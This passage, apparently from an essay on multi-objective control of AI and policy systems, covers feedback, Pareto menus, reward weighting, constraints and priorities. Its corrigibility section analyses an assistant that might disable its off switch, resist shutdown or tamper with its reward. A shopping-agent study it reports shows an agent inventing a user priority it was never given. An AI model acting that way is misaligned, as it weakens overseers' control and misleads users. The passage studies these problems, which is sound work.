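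Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but the run ended 120 steps after the shock. By the model's equations and default rates, a user with α = 0.5 would still have about 37% of the distance to cover at that point, compared with 6% for α = 0.1. Both would eventually cover it, because an assistant that keeps learning catches up. "Lock-in" is accurate only if the assistant stops learning; otherwise the model predicts a delay, which could still do harm if it lasted years.

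The paper also proves that under steady drift, any increase in the assistant's influence makes outcomes worse. This follows almost directly from the set-up, in which the assistant can only pull users towards their past. A real assistant might tell its user about changed conditions, which in the model would amount to a larger w. None of the rates were measured in real people, so the model is better for comparing designs than for predicting effect sizes.

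A deeper problem is the assumption that E, the values best suited to present conditions, are good. In a country sliding into dictatorship, valuing obedience and silence may make life easiest. Under the model, a citizen who keeps believing in free speech would count as maladapted, and an assistant that strengthens that belief would count as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish harmful from beneficial drift, and that holding on to earlier values may sometimes protect people.

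The difficulty is clearer in one of their own extensions, where people's values also shape social conditions, so assistants that hold users back slow down society as a whole. If institutions respond to people's values at the same rate as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed it would if people's values had no effect on it when there is no AI influence, and at a seventh of that speed when α = 0.5. Yet the user's lag rises only from 0.02 to 0.034, because conditions now move so slowly that people can nearly keep up. A society that has almost stopped changing therefore scores well. Whether that is stagnation or stability depends on where society was heading, which the score does not take into account.

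The paper's remedy has the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence, and learn faster, whenever its user falls far behind E. The assistant would need an estimate of E to do this, so its developers would have to decide which social changes people ought to catch up with.

### People who react

Feedback worked in the fishery because fish do not anticipate the agency's policy. In systems that include people, feedback can add to the problem, because people anticipate policy and adjust to it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern estimated under one policy is a poor guide to what will happen under another, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. It is similar to Goodhart's law, but it concerns the model used to predict an action's effects, whereas Goodhart's law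 concerns the measure of success.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation)

where all figures are percentages. When prices rise faster than people expected, firms see higher prices for their products before wages catch up, so they hire more workers. Inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. An economist who looks at the small ups and downs around that average finds that unemployment equals 8 minus inflation. The pattern is real and fits the data perfectly.

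A central bank has to minimise the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation. This objective includes both things the bank cares about, and the bank can measure them exactly. At 2% inflation and 6% unemployment, the sum is 40. According to an economist's formula, the best choice is 4% inflation, which should reduce unemployment to 4% and the sum to 32. It does so in the first year, but then people come to expect 4% inflation and the formula no longer holds.

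Suppose the bank responds sensibly by re-estimating the formula each year and choosing the best inflation rate again, while people expect the same inflation as the year before.

| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 60.5 |
| Eventually | 6 | 6 | 6 | 72 |

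The bank makes the best available choice every year, but its loss nearly doubles. More feedback doesn't help, because people expect more inflation after each correction. The bank isn't trying to change anyone's expectations, unlike systems that reshape what people want in order to raise their own score.

The bank can do much better with the same objective if its model includes people's reaction. In the long run, people expect whatever inflation they get, so unemployment is 6% at any inflation rate. The best rate is therefore zero, which gives a loss of 36. But the bank has to commit to zero inflation in advance. Otherwise, once people expect zero, it could reduce its loss to 18 for one year by choosing 3%, and if people foresee this, they won't expect zero in the first place. A bank bound by its commitment therefore achieves a lower loss than one that chooses afresh each year with the same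 objective. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used this kind of reasoning to argue that governments should follow fixed rules.

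## Keeping several objectives separate

The central bank that minimised unemployment squared plus inflation squared fixed the trade-off between them before it knew how hard either would be to reduce. It could instead have measured the two separately, worked out which combinations it could achieve, and left the choice to whoever answers for the result. Multi-objective methods drop the single score in this way, but they usually keep the other two features of the standard model. Designers still fix the list of objectives in advance, and the controller still tries to get as much of each as it can.

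### A menu of policies

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives one number at each step. A multi-objective learner receives a vector with one entry for each objective, so every policy has one expected total per objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir that has to supply both hydropower and irrigation. Suppose, with invented scores, that there are four Pareto-optimal policies for running the reservoir.

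| Policy | Power | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 9 |

The simplest way to find these policies is to train many times with different weights and keep each resulting policy. A more efficient method uses the policies found so far to choose the next weight. Let w be the weight on power and 1 − w the weight on irrigation.

1. Train once with w = 1, which gives A, and once with w = 0, which gives D.
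2. Find the weight at which A and D tie. A scores 2 + 8w and D scores 9 − 6w, so they tie at w = 0.5, where both score 6.
3. Train with w = 0.5. This gives B, which scores 7, so B joins the list.
4. Do the same for each new pair of neighbours. A and B tie at w = 2/3, and B and D tie at w = 3/8. Training at these weights finds nothing better, so the search ends.

Five training runs are enough because each policy's score changes linearly with w. A policy that beats all the stored ones at some weight must therefore also beat them at a tie point or at one of the two ends. This assumes that every run finds the best policy for its weight, which often doesn't happen in practice.

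A, B and D form a *coverage set* for weighted sums because they include a best policy for every possible weight. C is missing because it isn't the best policy for any weight, as with the split between the two villages. If the reservoir has to deliver at least 6 of power and 7 of irrigation every season, C is the only policy that works. If only averages matter, using B in two thirds of seasons and D in the rest gives 6.33 of power and 7 of irrigation. But Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random. An algorithm such as Pareto Q-learning can find C directly. For each state and action, it stores a set of reward vectors and discards only those that are not Pareto-optimal. In 2021 such algorithms worked only on problems small enough to write out as a table.

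The stored set lets the operator change the trade-off without retraining. When w is 0.7, A is the best policy, scoring 7.6 against 7.4 for B. If a drought makes irrigation more urgent and the operator lowers w to 0.3, D is best, with 7.2 against 6.6. The operator can then load D from the set, whereas a controller trained only on the first weighted sum would need retraining.

A stored set therefore works well when people's preferences drift, as long as they still want things on the list. It does not help when the system itself drifts. If silt reduces the lake's capacity, every figure in the table is out of date. Switching can also be expensive when the policy involves more than software. Hayes and colleagues mention military purchasing, where a submarine may take more than ten years to build and a government pays heavily for changing its plans.

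Comparing policies that make different trade-offs can also reveal better options. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. One study used a single reward and got acceptable results, but the other found better policies by trying several ways of combining the two aims. Designers who adjust one reward until the behaviour looks acceptable have no reason to look for a better policy.

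Separate scores also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. If it uses a single score, its records might show that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower, and the owner can learn very little from that. Records of separate scores might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then decide whether the estimate or the trade-off was wrong.

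### Hypervolume

To compare algorithms, researchers need to compare the whole menu of policies each one produces, and many use *hypervolume*. It is measured from a reference point that represents poor performance. With two objectives, it is the area of all the points that are at least as good as the reference point on both objectives and that at least one policy on the menu matches or beats on both. With three objectives it is a volume, and the definition extends to any number of objectives.

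If the reference point is zero on both objectives, A, B and D cover 3 × 9 + 5 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 61. Adding C brings the total to 64, so C contributes 3. Removing B from the original three leaves 41, so B contributes 20.

A larger hypervolume does not always mean a more useful menu. B alone covers 48, more than A and D together, but a farmer who cares only about irrigation would want D on the menu. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If that point moves from 0 to 2 on irrigation, A's contribution falls from 4 to nothing, although A itself has not changed. Hayes and colleagues consider such measures hard to interpret from a user's point of view, and would rather judge a menu by how well it serves the people likely to choose from it.

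### Weights that change during training

A menu of policies is harder to build for a large AI model, because each policy is a separate model with billions of parameters. It also gets harder with more objectives. If the weights on the objectives move in steps of a tenth, two objectives allow 11 combinations, four allow 286 and ten allow 92,378. According to Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, most existing methods are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use between two and four. One workaround they describe is to fine-tune one copy of the model for each objective and then blend the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants.

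Song (2026) reports in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that standard pipelines often rely on a single reward, and that keeping several objectives makes training slower and less stable. *Dynamic reward weighting* is a compromise that still combines the objectives into one total at each training step, but changes their weights as training goes on.

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of dynamic reward weighting, mainly on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model solved mathematics problems and received separate rewards for correctness, brevity and clarity.

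Their hypervolume version tests the model after each training step and measures how much the result adds to the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies the next step's rewards by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The multiplier is 0.5 when the model has gained no new ground and rises towards 2 when it has gained a lot. But it applies to the total reward, so the balance between the objectives stays as it was. One of the training algorithms in the study, GRPO, normally divides the rewards for each group of answers by their spread, which should cancel a multiplier that the whole group shares. Any gains from this version under GRPO may therefore be largely chance.

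The gradient version does change the balance. At each step it works out how each objective would change the model's parameters. It then raises the weight of objectives that call for a large change in a direction that also helps the others. These are the results under GRPO, averaged over the Pareto-optimal versions of the model from each run:

| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
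| Fixed, accuracy favoured | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, all equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, brevity and clarity favoured | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted by gradient | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The adjusted weights produced answers about a fifth shorter with no loss of accuracy. The weight on brevity fell from a third to about 0.2, because the model quickly learned to be brief and had more room to improve on the other objectives. Under another training algorithm, RLOO, the answers were again shorter and clearer, but accuracy was 0.820, compared with 0.830 for the best fixed weights.

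With two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy, and both versions brought only limited gains. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models either had little left to gain after pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn certain objectives. Better weighting can find improvements that fixed weights miss, but once those run out, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer. The gradient version is meant for cases where users have stated no preferences. It sets the trade-off according to what the model can still learn, which may have little to do with what users value.

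### Four objectives for one image

*APEX* (2026) trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on four objectives with adaptive weights. The objectives are legible text, predicted human preference, freedom from distortion, and beauty as scored by another model. The table compares the original model, two specialists each trained on one objective, a model trained with equal fixed weights, and one trained with adaptive weights.

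| Model | Text accuracy | Human preference | Freedom from distortion | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Text specialist | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| Preference specialist | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

With equal fixed weights, the model improved greatly at text but only slightly at beauty. This seems to be because the text scores varied much more. Suppose that, among the images generated for one prompt, text accuracy runs from 0 to 1 while the beauty score runs only from 0.53 to 0.55. Text accuracy then almost alone determines which images have the highest totals, despite the equal weights. The adaptive method corrects for this by rescaling each score to the same average and spread within each group of images. It then gives more weight to objectives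 that produce strong learning signals, conflict little with the others and have the most room to improve.

The adaptive model did better than the fixed-weight model on three objectives but worse on text, so a company that makes signs might well prefer the fixed weights. *APEX* reports 10.9 times the hypervolume for the adaptive method. Each hypervolume is the product of one model's four gains over the original, so a small gain on any objective makes the whole product small. Beauty alone, where the fixed-weight model gained only 0.12 points, accounts for a factor of 4.4. A hypervolume computed from ten checkpoints during training gives a ratio of 3.2, which is a fairer summary.

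Much of the improvement may also come from rescaling the scores. When the researchers removed that step and kept the adaptive weights, the three visual scores stagnated. The main experiments include no model with both fixed weights and rescaled scores, which would have separated the two effects. All the results come from single runs on one base model. Still, they are a useful warning that equal weights in any weighted sum may not give the objectives equal influence.

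### A priority nobody stated

AI agents that take instructions in ordinary language can undo this separation. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated online shops that, like real ones, promote some products over others. In one experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to buy products from catalogues of 2,112 items. Each request named two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop. The researchers changed only the order of the two preferences.

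In each catalogue one product was best on both preferences, so the ideal purchase involved no trade-off. The agent never found it, because it always stopped within the first three of 88 pages of results. Among the products it inspected, it bought the one that best met the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs. When the order was reversed, it bought the one that best met the other preference in 41 of 50 runs, so its choice usually depended on which preference was named first and not on a consistent preference for, say, long battery life.

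In its written reasons, the agent claimed that the user wanted to prioritise whatever came first. The request gave no such priority, and the agent did not ask. The guess isn't absurd, since many people begin with what matters most to them.

Li and colleagues tried to remedy a badly handled trade-off by fixing the objective in advance. Before it starts browsing, the agent writes a specification that lists the requirements, the preferences and only those priorities that the user stated. The specification does not change during the task. On its own, it raised the share of ideal purchases from zero to 6.7%, compared with 66.7% for a tool that let the agent check its search and its facts before buying. However, that share depends mostly on how far the agent searches, so it is a poor test of whether the specification removed the effect of word order.

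### Who sets the trade-off

Hayes and colleagues object to single rewards partly because such rewards leave the decision to engineers. An engineer writing the reward for a reservoir controller has to guess both what the government wants and how the controller will respond to the reward. If engineers supply a set of options instead, the government can choose after seeing the trade-offs of each. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) goes further and treats alignment as a question of governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it.

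A government usually has to answer to several groups. Suppose a power company, local farmers and lakeside residents rank three plans for a lake.

- Power company: X, then Y, then Z
- Farmers: Y, then Z, then X
- Residents: Z, then X, then Y

Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Majority voting is therefore circular and produces no ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and return a complete and consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

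- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Relaxing a condition can remove the problem. Suppose the plans lie on a line from most power to most irrigation, and each group likes a plan less the further it is from the group's favourite. If the number of groups is odd and no group ranks two plans equally, majority voting then gives a consistent order. The circle above can arise only if some group's preferences do not fit the line, perhaps because that group also cares about a third concern, such as the level of the lake.

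Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Rules that use cardinal scores, which record how strongly each group feels, can avoid its impossibility result. The table gives invented scores that agree with the rankings above and combines them by three rules. The *Nash* rule multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The *Gini* rule gives the lowest score the most weight, here 0.5, with 0.3 on the middle score and 0.2 on the highest.

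| Plan | Company | Farmers | Residents | Sum | Nash | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Y | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Z | 1 | 8 | 10 | 19 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Each rule gives a complete and consistent ranking, and none lets one group dictate the ranking. But the sum favours Z while the other two rules favour Y, so someone has to choose which rule to use.

The scores must also be comparable between groups. If the company doubles all its scores, the sums become 26, 24 and 20, and X wins, so the company has a reason to exaggerate. Doubling does not affect the Nash ranking, because it multiplies all three products equally, but the Nash rule needs an agreed zero. If the company adds 10 to each of its scores, Z wins under that rule. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if scores can't be compared between people. Using scores therefore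 avoids the result only if people can agree on something beyond their own rankings, such as a common unit or zero.

The same reasoning applies to the objectives of a single person. If a controller records only how each objective ranks the options, Arrow's theorem limits how it can combine the rankings. If it records amounts, someone has to put those amounts on a common scale.

### Working out which objectives apply

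Multi-objective methods take the list of objectives as given. Zhou and colleagues argue that an AI model in open-ended use must first work out which objectives apply to the case, which may be traded off, and whose interests count. They call this *contextual multi-objective optimisation*. The model's possible actions include answering, asking a question, refusing, and passing the matter to a person.

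Their argument rests on a short proof, in which an assistant can either send a patient's medical summary to a specialist or ask for permission first. In one case the patient has already agreed, and in the other the patient has not. If each action gets the same scores for helpfulness, accuracy and speed in both cases, any fixed weighted sum of those scores must rank the actions the same way both times, so it must be wrong in one of them.

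Zhou and colleagues present this as a failure of weighted sums that ignore context, but the proof applies to any rule that uses only those three scores, including one that keeps them separate to the end. If the controller also records whether the patient has agreed, even a single score can give the right answer. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score can work once the input includes the relevant context. The failure in this example therefore comes from missing information, which keeping the scores separate doesn't supply.

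One proposed test for whether a single score is good enough has three conditions. The score's ranking of actions should agree closely with human judgement, choosing the top-scoring action should rarely break a rule that applies, and neither result should get much worse under deliberately difficult conditions. Developers can measure all three if they have human judgements reliable enough to compare with.

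It is doubtful whether current models can recognise which objectives apply. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 test prompts in which values conflicted, legitimate stakeholders disagreed or essential information was missing. Four models gave 364 responses, of which 13.7% dealt with the difficulty properly and 27.2% did so at least partly. The set is small and artificial, and Bao and colleagues offer it as a demonstration, but the shopping agent made a similar mistake when it invented a priority instead of asking. Bao and colleagues also write that multi-objective learning "preserves trade-offs but not legitimacy", since setting out the possible trade-offs does not establish who has the right to choose among them.

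### What a longer list can and cannot repair

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted-attribute theorem also applies to multi-objective methods. As *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, researchers usually assume that the user's score rises with every objective on the list. The theorem covers any continuous score that does, including weighted sums, Nash products and more elaborate functions.

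Under the theorem's assumptions, every policy on the menu drives the unlisted attribute to its floor, so choosing carefully among them cannot protect it. A policy that left the attribute above its floor would not be Pareto-optimal, because the controller could trade some of it for more of a listed attribute without reducing any other listed one.

In the recommender example, a menu built from only revenue and engagement quality lets the operator choose mixes ranging from all revenue to all engagement quality, but every option has zero diversity and zero community well-being. If the designers add diversity to the list of objectives, the operator can protect it, but well-being is still zero in every option. The menu includes the balanced option, with five points for each objective, only when all four are on the list.

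A longer list of objectives therefore protects the attributes on it, but if one missing attribute can fall far enough, that loss can outweigh everything gained by adding the others. Only a complete list removes that risk. In practice, training seldom reaches the true Pareto front, so some stored policies may preserve a missing attribute by accident. An operator who later thinks to measure that attribute could look for those policies, but training new ones would be more reliable.

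Adding objectives also makes the menu of Pareto-optimal options less helpful. Suppose a designer scores 1,000 options on objectives that are unrelated to one another. With two objectives, about 7 of the options are Pareto-optimal on average. With four there are about 76, and with ten about 765, because almost every option is better than any given rival on at least one objective. Measurement error adds to the problem, since one score that is too high by chance can keep an option on the menu. The people choosing then need another way to narrow the options, and the obvious one is to say how much each objective matters.

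### Every choice implies a trade-off

Defenders of a single score can reply that the menu only postpones the trade-off, since the reservoir runs one policy in the end. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), users who inspect a set of policies and pick one make "an implicit trade-off between the objectives". An observer can roughly infer that trade-off from the choice. If an operator uses weighted sums and picks B over A and D, the weight on power must be between 3/8 and 2/3. No set of weights would lead to picking C, but C does maximise other single scores, such as one that reaches its maximum only for policies with at least 6 of power and 7 of irrigation.

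This reply is correct about any one choice, and it shows that people with separate scores still have to decide what matters more. But that doesn't mean they should decide before training. A government that sees the table knows that moving from A to B gains four points of irrigation and loses two of power, while moving from B to D gains three of irrigation and loses five of power. Someone who sets a weight in advance has to guess these trade-offs. A series of choices also may not fit a single score, because people may change their minds or be unable to compare some of the options.

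A menu is therefore most useful when the people responsible expect their priorities to change or don't know in advance what is achievable. If they already know how much weight to give each objective and those weights are stable, as with goods that have known market prices, a weighted sum fixed in advance gives the same answer with less work.

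## Limits, priorities and target ranges

A controller that scores each objective separately can still pursue as much of each as possible, even when this harms something the objectives omit. Designers can instead set limits on what it may give up, rank its objectives, or reward it only for keeping a quantity inside a range. These designs drop unlimited maximisation but can leave the rest of the standard model in place, because designers may still fix the limits, rankings and ranges before operation.

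### Limits on what may be given up

A *constraint* is a condition that must hold even if the controller could gain by breaking it. In the recommender example, the controller maximised ad revenue (A) plus engagement quality (B) and drove content diversity (C) and community well-being (D) to zero. The table shows what happens if the designer keeps that incomplete score but adds limits. As before, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, and utility is A + B + C + D.

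| Limits | A and B, each | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| C and D at least 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| C at least 5 | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| C and D at least 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

With both limits at 5, the controller reaches the best possible total, although its score still ignores half of what matters. If the designer forgets well-being, well-being falls to zero as before, because the omitted-attribute argument applies to anything that has neither a score nor a limit. Limits of 7 protect both attributes but keep the system where it started, because they use 98 of the 100 units.

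A real designer would not know that 5 is the right number, but any shared limit between 3 and 6 gives a total of at least 18.8, which is better than a perfect limit on diversity alone. In this example, limiting every attribute matters more than setting each limit exactly.

### How a limit acts as a price

The usual way to enforce limits is to give each one a price, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. With limits of 5, the controller maximises

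A + B + λ(C − 5) + μ(D − 5)

where λ is the price of diversity and μ the price of well-being. Both start at zero. While a limit is broken, the training program raises its price in proportion to the shortfall. While there is a surplus, the program lowers the price, though never below zero. Suppose each round adds a tenth of the shortfall. The two prices then stay equal:

| Round | Price | A and B, each | C and D, each | Shortfall |
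|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 5.84 | 3.99 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 5.56 | 4.37 | 0.63 |
| Eventually | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The final price measures how much revenue and quality would be lost by raising a limit slightly. At a price of 1, raising the limit on diversity would lose about as much revenue and quality as it adds in diversity. With limits of 7, the price is 7, so the limits are too strict for a designer who values all four attributes equally.

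Once the price has settled at 1, the controller behaves as if it were maximising an equally weighted sum of all four attributes. But if users' attention shrinks, so that the squares can sum to only 64, diversity and well-being fall to 4 under a fixed weighted sum. Under the limits they stay at 5, because the price rises to about 1.9, whereas the weights stay fixed. Limits are therefore the better choice when something bad happens below a known level.

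Raising the penalty for breaking a limit has a serious drawback, because the penalty rises only after the controller has broken the limit. This is tolerable in a simulator, but it makes the method useless for a limit that a system must never break, such as the pressure at which a boiler bursts.

The price may also fail to settle. In the example of the two villages, a controller can send 10 units of water to either village or 4 to each. Its goal is now to send the upper village as much as possible while the lower one gets at least 4 units every week. If the controller checks each option against that limit, it immediately chooses the split. If it instead puts a price on the lower village's water, it sends everything to the upper village when the price is below 1 and everything to the lower one when the price is above 1. The split never scores highest at any price. The price ends up moving back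 and forth around 1, so the lower village gets 10 units in 40% of weeks and none in the rest, which averages exactly 4 units a week but misses the minimum in most weeks.

A controller will also go right up to a limit. If the minimum diversity is 5, it will stop at a measured 5, and if that measurement is slightly too high, the true diversity is below the limit. Designers therefore need a margin for error, much as Pauly and Froese recommend for fish stocks.

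### Strict priorities and slack

Under lexicographic priority, a lower objective only breaks ties on the higher ones. No weighted sum can reproduce this rule exactly. But exact ties are rare when the controller measures outcomes on a fine scale, so the lower objectives almost never affect the choice. Suppose one factory plan has an expected 2.0000 accidents a year and another has 2.0001, but the second produces twice as much. A controller that strictly ranks safety above output chooses the first plan.

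In the recommender example, ranking the attributes in the order A, B, C, D selects the state (10, 0, 0, 0). Only one state has an A of 10, so there is no tie for the other three attributes to break. The total of 10 is worse than the total from maximising A + B without limits.

*Slack* fixes this by treating near-ties as ties. The controller finds the best achievable value of the first objective and keeps every option within, say, 10% of it. Among those, it finds the best value of the second objective, again keeps every option within 10%, and continues down the list. At the last objective, it picks the best of the remaining options.

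| Slack at each rank | A | B | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 4.3 | 3.75 | 6.5 | 19.6 |

Giving up one point of revenue allows a gain of more than four points in engagement quality, so a little slack helps a lot. But the amount of slack then matters as much as the ranking. For example, at 50% slack, the attribute ranked last ends up highest. Choosing the slack means deciding how much of one thing to give up for another, which is the decision strict priorities were meant to avoid.

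The controller must also measure slack from the best available option, not between pairs of options. Suppose three plans score 10, 9.5 and 9 on safety and 1, 2 and 3 on output, and safety scores within 0.6 of each other count as tied. In pairwise comparisons, the second plan beats the first on output, the third beats the second on output, and the first beats the third on safety, so every plan loses to another. If the controller instead measures slack from the best safety score, 10, only the first two plans are close enough, and it chooses the second for its higher output.

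### Ranked scores for an assistant that accepts correction

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies priorities to AI systems that people may need to stop. An agent is *corrigible* if it remains open to correction, shutdown and modification. In Nayebi's basic model, an assistant proposes an action and then has three choices. It can wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off, go ahead and disable the off switch, or shut itself down. Five separate scores rate the result, in this order of importance:

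1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative.
2. Access to the off switch, with a penalty for changing the chance that it works.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, with a penalty for changing how well a set of other goals could be met, such as keeping the power supply on.
5. Usefulness at the task, within fixed bounds.

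The combination is a weighted sum with gaps between the weights, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic. A weighted sum works here because the scores are bounded. Suppose usefulness runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest possible penalty for a side effect is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy the paper's conditions. An assistant that acts without waiting loses 68 points on deference but can gain at most 67 from truthfulness, low impact and usefulness combined. If the smallest penalty were 0.001, the weight on low impact would have to exceed 2,000.

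Nayebi's Theorem 1 shows that, in a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact minimal, and is as useful as it can be within those limits. This doesn't make the assistant beneficial, because a person might approve harmful actions. Nayebi proves that the assistant does no harm on average under two further assumptions. The person must be vigilant, always switching the assistant off when the available information makes shutdown look better than the action, and immediate shutdown must be harmless on average. Vigilance is a demanding assumption when the assistant knows more than the person.

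A second theorem allows for imperfect learning and planning. With the weights above, the chance of a violation is at most about 11 times the combined error, so an error of 0.01 permits violations in up to 11% of cases. The error is measured on the weighted total, which spans more than 150 points, so 0.01 is already very accurate. The paper's abstract describes a mean-squared error, but the theorem's bound depends on the *largest* error in any situation. Developers can estimate an average error from test data but can hardly ever establish the largest one, and a controller that maximises the learned score is likely to favour situations where the score is too high.

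The extension to many rounds, which also covers copies that the assistant creates, applies only to assistants that hardly plan ahead, whereas the usual worry about shutdown concerns assistants that do. The extension requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest possible size of the weighted total. By the paper's definitions, the margin for side effects is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the assistant values the next round at less than a ninth of the present one.

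Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent can gain a lot by tampering with its reward and the reward is positive in catastrophic states. But Nayebi's own five scores add up to one number, so the solution must come from the content of the scores, above all the large reward for waiting, rather than from keeping them separate. Separate scores do let developers test truthfulness without having to disentangle it from usefulness.

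Finally, no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break these rules. If a program could do this, it could also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This limit matters most for an agent that an attacker has altered. A program can still check whether an agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps.

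### Priorities in published codes

AI companies now publish rankings of this sort in ordinary language. Microsoft released a draft code for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

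This is close to Nayebi's order, with deference at the top and usefulness at the bottom. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also generally puts safety and support for human oversight first. But apart from a few absolute prohibitions, the model is meant to weigh its priorities together in an overall judgement, which allows something like slack. OpenAI's Model Spec mainly ranks instructions by who gives them, with the company's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

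A strict ranking of human control, taken literally, would cause the same trouble as the factory's accident figures. Almost any automated step leaves people slightly less involved, so a model that refused every reduction in control could do very little. In practice, readers of such a code probably treat human control as a threshold, met if people can see what the model is doing and stop it. What the code requires then depends on where that threshold lies. When the draft came out, Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so there is no evidence of how models behave under it.

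### Essential variables and target ranges

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, based his account of control on ranges. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he called a quantity an *essential variable* if an organism must keep it within certain limits to survive, as with body temperature or blood sugar. An animal does not benefit from ever-higher levels of either, so a score for each should be constant within its range and fall above and below it.

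A controller needs enough different responses to keep a system within its target range. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* (1956) says roughly that a controller can counter a variety of disturbances only if it has a matching variety of responses. Suppose 12 kinds of disturbance can strike a system, and under any one response each kind leads to a different outcome. A controller with three responses then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12/3 = 4. Three responses may be enough if all four outcomes lie inside the target range, but holding the system to one exact outcome would take 12.

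In 1952, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen reached a related rule for economic policy, that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. The same rule applies to heating a room. Suppose the room is at 58 degrees Fahrenheit and 60% humidity, and each unit of heating adds 2 degrees and removes 3 percentage points of humidity. Five units bring the room to 68 degrees but lower the humidity to 45%. An owner who wants 68 degrees and 50% humidity cannot get both with the heater alone, however well the thermostat works. Adding a humidifier would solve the problem, but adding a second heater would not, because it would change temperature and humidity in the same proportion as the first.

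Tinbergen's rule is less restrictive when the targets are ranges. If the owner accepts anything from 66 to 70 degrees and from 45% to 50% humidity, four to five units of heating satisfy both. By the same rule, an operator who can adjust only one weight in the ranking program of the feeds described earlier generally cannot hold revenue, quality, diversity and well-being at four separate targets, even if someone measures all four.

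### What a bounded target leaves unprotected

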